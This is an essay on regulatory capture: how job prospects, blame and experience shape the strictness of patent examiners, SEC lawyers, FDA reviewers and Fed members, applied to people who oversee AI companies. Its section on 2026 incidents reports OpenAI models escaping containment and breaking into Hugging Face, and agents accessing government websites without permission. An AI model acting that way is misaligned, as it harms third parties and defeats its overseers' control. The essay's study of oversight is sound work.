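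Under either hypothesis, she could act this way without changing her mind about AI. Being lenient only to get a job would be strategic expression.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave after a few years to join law firms that file patent applications for inventors. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, but one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. The office's letters about an application name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

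Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked 1,023,669 patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners couldn't pick easy applications from firms they liked.

Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers than for other firms. The 8.5-point estimate adjusts for how often each examiner granted patents and how often each firm received them overall. Its uncertainty range is about 3 to 14 points.

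This gap doesn't prove that examiners were seeking jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann's model of an examiner's decision is, in simplified form:

protection granted = θ × (her wish to work for the firm) + (protection she thinks the firm deserves)

Capture means that θ is greater than zero. But an examiner might want to work for a firm because she admires its applications. She would then grant it more patents and later join it, even if θ were zero. The researchers therefore looked for things that would affect where an examiner wanted to work, or her chances of getting a job, without affecting the quality of the applications:

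- **Location.** Examiners also granted 5.0 points more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. These firms never hired them, but were places where they might have applied.
- **The job market.** The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Firms took on about three times as many examiners in a year of strong growth such as 2005 as in a weak one such as 2009.
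- **University.** Examiners who later left for a law firm granted more patents to firms near the university where they had studied, and were more likely to find jobs in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The job market result is the best evidence that the leniency was strategic, because an examiner who admired a firm's work would have little reason to admire it less in a recession.

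The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also seem to have been weaker. They received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, as one would expect if examiners had lowered their standards. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit bargain, because an unspoken understanding would have the same effect.

### SEC lawyers who were tougher

deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 196 still worked for the SEC and 37 had left for employers other than law firms. The other 103 had joined private law firms.

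The researchers measured a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether she referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the company's chief executive. They didn't use the number of wins, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can be harsh or mild.

The lawyers who joined law firms had won larger damages, in cases that involved damages, but did not differ on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

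Talent, rather than the job prospect, could explain this, since better lawyers may win larger damages and also receive better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that if so, everyone who left for a good job should have looked tough, but only those who joined specialist firms did. They also controlled for education and experience. But specialist firms may be the best judges of talent in this field, so the study doesn't firmly show that the job prospect made anyone tougher.

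Some results also suggested leniency. Among lawyers who went to specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, near senior SEC officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. Personal contacts are probably most useful in those settings.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer could do a future employer a much bigger favour by persuading her colleagues not to charge its client. The SEC doesn't publish data on targets it investigated but didn't charge. The researchers tried to check this indirectly, using cases with heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop, and found no sign of leniency there either.

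Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, accepted the findings but said they covered only part of the problem. He told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

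Firms that sue companies on behalf of investors need skills similar to those of SEC lawyers and can pay well, but they hardly ever recruit from the SEC, according to ProMarket. If employers were paying only for enforcement skill, we would expect these firms to compete for SEC lawyers too. Defence firms may also be paying for knowledge of how the SEC makes decisions, or for contacts there. Or SEC lawyers may just prefer defence work.

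### Is capture a trait or a situation?

Both studies looked at decisions and didn't ask people what they believed. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) used data on both the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors and how tough their enforcement was. It examined whether being "captured" is a lasting trait that some inspectors acquire from their careers in the industry.

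A study of nursing home inspectors found three distinct kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes have in meeting standards, and not being tough. The first two were more common among inspectors who hoped to get a job in the industry, whether or not they had worked in it before. The hope may not have caused the sympathy, because someone who already likes an industry is more likely to want to work there. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes.

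Inspectors' attitudes and career histories explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules. An inspector could sympathise with managers and still write up their violations. If AI overseers are similar, a tester who speaks warmly of a company may still report its failures, and a change in her tone would be a poor guide to her decisions. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and that remedies should fit it.

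They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. The SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms had also been tougher than those who stayed. A revolving door can therefore make an agency more lenient by removing its strictest staff, even if the prospect of an industry job doesn't soften anyone.

### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference between the two jobs is whether leniency helps a potential employer. A patent examiner helps a law firm that may hire her when she grants its client a patent, whereas an SEC lawyer's strict enforcement probably brings more clients to the defence firms she might join.

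How closely others check the work also matters. Patent office supervisors approve most decisions with little checking, and a weak patent may go unnoticed for years. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, argues in court against skilled opponents who will notice if she is bad at her job, and some of them may be her future colleagues.

The studies also make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared different lawyers. Both results could be true of the same person. Suppose a government tester assesses five AI companies, and her strictness is 8 out of 10 with four of them but 6 with the one she hopes to join. Her average is 7.6. A colleague who plans to stay in government scores 7 with all five. Comparing the two testers suggests that hoping for an industry job makes people stricter by 0.6 points, but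 the first tester is 2 points more lenient with the company she hopes to join than with the others.

The prospect of an industry job seems to make credit rating analysts somewhat more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe a study by Elisabeth Kempf of analysts who later joined firms they had rated. These analysts gave their future employers modestly higher ratings, although they were more accurate than other analysts overall. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also finds that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary with the agency they studied.

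AI testers, like patent examiners, may be judging a possible employer, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Much of their work is confidential, so a lenient judgement could easily go unnoticed. But AI companies also need people who can find dangerous behaviour in models, just as defence firms need people who understand enforcement. An ambitious tester may therefore search thoroughly for technical flaws, since finding them shows her skill, but be more lenient in judging whether the company's managers acted responsibly.

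### Moves between AI oversight and AI companies

In September 2026, Paul Christiano moved from CAISI, a US government testing body, to OpenAI's board, the most prominent recent move from such a body. He recused himself at CAISI from matters involving OpenAI. His appointment added to criticism that AI companies were recruiting senior officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

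In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. While he was still being hired, the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes no reason beyond a decision to move in a different direction. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

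If those reports are right, Burns lost an oversight job because of his ties to a developer before he could show whether those ties affected his judgement. Fall resigned in July. In November the body still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

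Other Americans moved to AI companies from broader policy jobs. Dean Ball advised the White House on emerging technology for much of 2025 and then joined a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. In June 2026 he announced that he would lead a new "Strategic Futures" team at OpenAI, as Page (2026) reports in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, lists several former Biden administration officials at Anthropic. One of them, Joel Meyer, had set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

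In the UK, Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds research. He resigned from ARIA within days. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards against a conflict of interest had lasted five days, and that members of parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the arrangement. ARIA doesn't oversee AI developers, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to hold both kinds of job at once than of lenient oversight.

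Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management was the most direct. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) dates his appointment to 4 August 2026, the month he left the trust, so he had little or no waiting period. A trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason not to antagonise the people who could offer it, though the move doesn't show that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee.

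Several of these jobs involve dealing with governments, where contacts are valuable, so they are more like the cases in which deHaan and colleagues found signs of leniency. Christiano's appointment fits the other hypothesis better, because OpenAI's Foundation publicly praised his expertise and independence.

No published study seems to have measured how any of these people treated their future employers before they moved. Outsiders would struggle to measure this because the trustees' deliberations are private and the US testing body stopped publishing its research in 2026. A testing body could do it internally by assigning testers to companies at random, keeping each tester's first draft, and later checking whether those who left had been easier on the companies that hired them. The sample would be small for years, but random assignment would also make it harder for testers to volunteer to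 test companies they wanted to join.

### What a waiting period can prevent

A "cooling-off" period bars former officials from certain work for a fixed time after they leave. *Revolving Doors—We Got It Backwards* (2021) describes such periods for senior officials as one of the most common methods of fighting regulatory capture. Their effectiveness depends on which kinds of work they bar.

When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally appear before the SEC for its clients for one year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. The rule kept him from lobbying his former staff days after leaving, but he was still free to take the job and earn the salary.

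A rule like that gives an official little reason to be stricter before she leaves. Even a one-year ban on taking the job at all might not be enough. Suppose a patent examiner earning $104,000 expects to earn $160,000 at a law firm for ten years. The move is worth an extra $560,000 to her, before any raises. If she has to stay in her old job for another year and earns the higher salary for only nine, the move is still worth $504,000. If she must leave government before the year begins, the wait costs her more, especially if she can't find other well-paid work.

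A one-year ban might also do more in AI than in patent law because a tester's confidential knowledge of a rival's unreleased model, or of how the government tests for dangerous behaviour, could be out of date after a year. The ban would then protect competitors and the government's test methods, even if it did little to change how the tester treated her future employer.

Neither of the two main studies tested a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs. The closest evidence is Tabakovic and Wollmann's finding that examiners were less lenient when firms were hiring fewer people, which suggests that making industry jobs harder to get would reduce leniency. But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that governments should restrict moves to industry. Restrictions could deter talented people from joining the agency, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work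 harder even if it also biases them. deHaan and colleagues likewise expect that the SEC would have to pay more, or lose good lawyers, if it barred such moves.

Waiting periods for people who leave also don't cover people who arrive from industry. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight* describes research in which regulators' old professional ties biased them even when they had no financial stake or continuing relationship. The bias faded as they gained several years' experience as regulators, so the usual restrictions of one or two years may be too short. The SEC evidence is more reassuring, since deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and other lawyers in a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases.

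Recusal can begin earlier than a waiting period, since a testing body could require an official to step aside from decisions about a company as soon as she starts discussing a job there. This would cover the weeks when she is most tempted, but it would miss any leniency she shows in the years when she only hopes for an offer. That gap matters because the patent examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them.

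Companies can also influence policy without hiring anyone. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about how industry influences AI policy. Such interviews can identify channels worth studying, but they don't measure each one's effect. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations and related requests for information to see whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. This gives little support to the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators, though the study didn't test whether officials followed the companies' advice.

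Makkai and Braithwaite considered it a flawed policy to restrict movement between a regulator and the industry it regulates. The case against strict limits is probably stronger for AI, because so many of the people who can test advanced models have worked for developers or may want to. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so it cannot easily offer higher pay to make up for a long ban. A second tester could instead repeat a sample of each assessment, as happened with pollution readings under the Gujarat reform. This would catch some leniency, whether it came from ambition, friendship or loyalty to a former employer, and the agency could go on hiring people with industry experience.

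## What makes overseers stricter?

Paul Christiano sounded more alarmed after he joined OpenAI's board, and officials in other fields have also become stricter in office, even though friendships, fees and job prospects mostly give overseers reasons to be lenient. Overseers may become stricter because something has visibly gone wrong, because they fear blame for approving something harmful, or because of what they have lived through.

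Most of the measured effects are modest. The AI incidents of July to September 2026 may have had a larger effect, since people in very different positions called for more restraint afterwards. This suggests that their views changed more because they learned from the same events than because of oversight roles.

### Bank supervisors after a crisis

Many American banks failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and from 1989 to 1992 banks cut business lending by about 23% in real terms. *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher during the Credit Crunch?* (Berger, Kyle and Scalise, 2001) tested whether supervisors became tougher in those years and then relaxed during the boom of 1993 to 1998.

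Many banks really were in worse condition, so worse ratings alone would not show that examiners had become stricter. The researchers compared ratings for banks in similar condition, as measured by the kinds of figures examiners use, such as capital, bad loans and earnings.

Examiners rated banks from 1 (best) to 5. A small New England bank previously rated 2 had a 9.4% chance of getting a 1 under the standards of 1986–88 and a 6.9% chance under the tougher standards of 1989–92. Overall, the change worsened the ratings of about 3% of banks. The effect was larger in a simpler model, where an average bank's chance of a satisfactory rating (1 or 2) fell from 74.2% to 65.0%.

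Examiners might have become stricter because they noticed trouble that didn't yet show in a bank's accounts. To check, the researchers also accounted for each bank's bad loans and losses over the next three years. Examiners still appeared to have become stricter, but by less.

During the boom, examiners became more lenient again, though by the main estimate about half of the toughening in ratings remained. They were even more lenient about individual loans, classing fewer as problematic than they would have done before the crisis.

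Some of this relaxation was official policy. In March 1993 the federal agencies began a joint programme to encourage lending. It cut paperwork, made it easier for banks to appeal, and stopped examiners from criticising healthy banks for making some small-business loans with little documentation.

Berger and colleagues followed banks rather than examiners, so their results can't show whether individual examiners changed their minds, obeyed new instructions or were replaced. The programme does suggest one way that strictness can end, because the shortage of credit became the more pressing problem once the failures were in the past. An AI company's pause after an incident could come under similar pressure when its drawbacks become clearer than the danger that prompted it.

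### Blame for approving and blame for delaying

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its most famous decision was not to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who held it up, received national honours. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* quotes a commentary saying that other FDA staff learned from this that they would get no credit for saving lives by approving a drug quickly. The institute campaigns against regulation, but the claim is plausible because people harmed by a drug can often be identified, while patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner usually can't.

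The political scientist Daniel Carpenter put the FDA's concern for its reputation into a mathematical model. In Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, the agency watches a drug's trials and records the harm it sees by time *t*:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. The longer the agency watches, the better it can tell the two apart. If the trials run four times as long, the typical error in its estimate of μ halves.

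Approval is hard to reverse, and a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public. So the agency approves a drug only when:

payoff from approval > expected damage to its reputation + value of waiting for more evidence

An agency that ignored the value of waiting would approve the same drug earlier. The model assumes a concern for reputation rather than measuring it, but it shows how officials could be cautious without being timid or hostile to industry.

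A simpler calculation shows how blame could affect Judith, the invented member of an AI safety committee. Suppose people will blame her by an amount *H* if she approves a model that causes serious harm, and by *D* if she blocks one that would have been safe. If she only wants to minimise blame, the highest chance of harm she will accept is:

t = D/(D + H)

If *H* is 19 times *D*, she will accept a risk of up to 5%. If a scandal elsewhere doubles *H*, her limit falls to about 2.6%, even though she thinks the model is as dangerous as before. If instead *H* stays the same and *D* doubles because her colleagues become twice as annoyed by delays, her limit rises to about 9.5%.

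The FDA gets blamed for delay too. Carpenter found that it reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. A 1992 law led to review deadlines, and Harvard Gazette reports that he found approvals bunched in the two months before them. Drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as those approved in the months after it.

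How strict an AI overseer is depends on whose blame she notices. The public would blame a safety committee for approving a model that caused a disaster, but executives may complain about a delay the same afternoon the committee orders it. Since OpenAI's committee doesn't publish individual votes, the public can't give a member credit for voting no.

Carpenter's model also suggests that faster approvals need not be a sign of regulatory capture. The agency approves products from familiar companies sooner because it is less uncertain about them, even when those companies have below-average safety records. A committee that reviews one developer's models for years might likewise speed up without becoming more tolerant of risk.

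### The FDA after Vioxx

The withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 is a partial test of whether a scandal makes reviewers more cautious. Two years later, many drug companies and industry observers said that the FDA had become more willing to refuse new drugs or new uses for existing ones, according to KFF Health News' *Experts Say FDA More Cautious in Approving New Drugs*. The FDA denied this, and companies whose products it has delayed have a reason to call it too cautious.

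Some numbers fit the companies' account. In 2005, only one of 14 "me-too" drugs, which resemble drugs already on sale, won approval at the first attempt, a ten-year low, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. But the count covers few drugs and doesn't adjust for the quality of the applications, which may have been weaker that year.

In 2007 the FDA said that any effect of public criticism on its actions was "very hard to quantify" (Lawrence Journal-World, 2007). Chris Milne, who studied drug development at Tufts University, told the newspaper that the FDA had added checks, especially for heart and liver side effects, but that the trend in approvals was not yet clear.

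Even a clear rise in refusals could have resulted from learning. Vioxx provided real evidence about similar drugs, so an outside scientist might also have become more wary of Arcoxia, a related drug that Vioxx's maker, Merck, wanted to sell. Fear of blame would be a better explanation if reviewers also became stricter about drugs that Vioxx provided no evidence about, such as the cancer drug Avastin. The FDA delayed Avastin's approval for breast cancer in 2006, but one delay can't establish that pattern, because the FDA may have had ordinary scientific reasons.

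Colleagues can also encourage strictness. *Drug Kingpin*, Issues in Science and Technology's critical review of Carpenter's later book, describes regulators who feel they gain their colleagues' esteem by refusing a product that might be harmful. Colleagues could have the same effect at a government testing body where people admire whoever finds the worst flaw.

### Central bankers who lived through inflation

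There is much better evidence about individuals at the US Federal Reserve, where members of the interest-rate committee vote by name. Members who favour higher rates to control inflation are called hawks, and those more willing to keep rates low are called doves. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020) examined whether members' own lifetime experience of inflation helps explain which group they fall into.

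For each member at each date, the researchers calculated the inflation forecast she would make if she had learned only from inflation during her own lifetime, with more weight on recent years. When a quarter's inflation is surprisingly high or low, the formula revises her expectations in proportion to 3.044 divided by her age in quarters. This ratio is about 1.7% at age 45 and 1.2% at 65, so the same surprise affects a younger member more. The researchers took the 3.044 from an earlier study of ordinary consumers, so they couldn't choose a value to suit the central bankers.

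The researchers then compared these calculated forecasts with the ones members submitted for reports to Congress between 1992 and 2004. Members behaved as if they put about 37% weight on their own experience and 63% on the forecast by the Federal Reserve's staff. The weight on experience was 40% when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between members, so appointing people with different fixed outlooks can't explain the whole result.

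Members' experience also helped predict their votes. The data cover 7,350 votes at 659 meetings from 1951 to 2014, including 265 dissents for tighter policy and 160 for looser policy. At a typical meeting, members' experience-based forecasts differed by about 0.1 percentage points. A member whose forecast was higher by that amount was 1.2 percentage points more likely to dissent for tighter policy (the average was about 4%) and 0.8 points less likely to dissent for looser policy (the average was about 2.4%).

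Henry Wallich, a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986, is the extreme case. He was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through its hyperinflation as a child. As a governor he dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the Fed's history, and 24 of the 26 dissents that researchers could classify were hawkish. But he is only one person, and he may have been a hawk for other reasons.

The researchers also scored the language of 4,294 speeches, 264 of them by Ben Bernanke, who is now a trustee of Anthropic. Members sounded slightly more hawkish when their experience implied higher inflation, even when the researchers compared only speeches by the same member.

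These effects don't come from the job, since ordinary consumers show them too. In the earlier study, consumers put even more weight on their own experience, about 67%. The central bankers were learning by the definition used here, but not very well. Earlier research found that their departures from the staff forecast made their predictions less accurate. Malmendier and colleagues think experience mainly changes members' beliefs about future inflation, though they accept that these beliefs can't be cleanly separated from how much members dislike inflation.

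If AI overseers learn the same way, those who have followed the field for only a few years may react most strongly to an accident and relax most after a quiet period. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the formula on people's views of AI.

### The AI incidents of 2026

According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, two OpenAI models escaped containment in July 2026, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack as a sign of growing risk. It also cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had paused training of frontier models and moved resources to safety.

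OpenAI later disclosed other incidents, including some in which agents accessed government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company paused training of its most advanced models again in late September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

People with very different jobs called for restraint during or soon after these events:

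| Who | What they did | Why it may not show a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI director | Called for developers to slow down where necessary | He was already worried in 2023 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Endorsed a slowdown and said safeguards were inadequate | His company was under political pressure |
| Anthropic's executives | Proposed that developers slow down | The chief executive had signed a letter about controlling the pace in July |
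| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Resigned days after reading METR's report on the attack | He already worried about a race between companies |
| Researchers and government officials | Called for stronger oversight | Some may have wanted it before July |

A chief executive, a researcher with no oversight role and outside critics also spoke in favour of restraint. If serving as an overseer had caused the shift, we would expect directors and government testers to change their views while similar people elsewhere did not. The people outside those roles had seen some of the same evidence as the overseers, so learning from it is the simplest explanation for both groups.

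Altman's case is particularly useful because a slowdown could cost his company money. In early September he said GPT-6 Astra would drive "a boom of entrepreneurship", and within weeks he endorsed slowing development.

But he may have been speaking strategically. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as technology companies faced new pressure to be accountable. OpenAI also didn't hold back all its models. It had added two others, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and planned to release more soon, according to Israel National News.

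The public statements also don't show how much each person's views changed. Like the members who stayed on Judith's committee, OpenAI's directors could have become stricter but still changed less than a comparison group.

People whose views stayed the same had less reason to say so. Helen Toner, who gave her worry a middling score in September, may be one of them, and so may Zvi, who had already expected the fast progress that surprised Christiano in November. An accident should change the estimate of someone who thought it impossible much more than the estimate of someone who had long predicted it.

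### Can argument do it without new events?

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger from AI. Half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and half were concerned specialists. The two groups tried to work out together why they disagreed, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration.

The groups remained far apart after the discussions. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

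This doesn't prove that arguments never change people's minds. The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and many had probably heard the main arguments before. Also, nothing that happened during a two-month project could settle a question about 2100.

In 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk. The mostly non-expert audience became more worried, but none of the few experts did.

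Arguments may therefore have more influence on overseers who are new to the subject. Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist on Anthropic's trust, may be more open to a good argument about AI risk than Christiano. An overseer may also hear her colleagues' arguments for much longer than two months, and with less opposition than the debate participants faced.

New estimates from the same 22 people would be useful now. If the sceptics have changed their estimates much more since July 2026 than they did during the debate, that would suggest accidents can persuade people who weren't persuaded by arguments. The institute would need to ask other sceptics too, because three years of general progress in AI could also have changed their minds.
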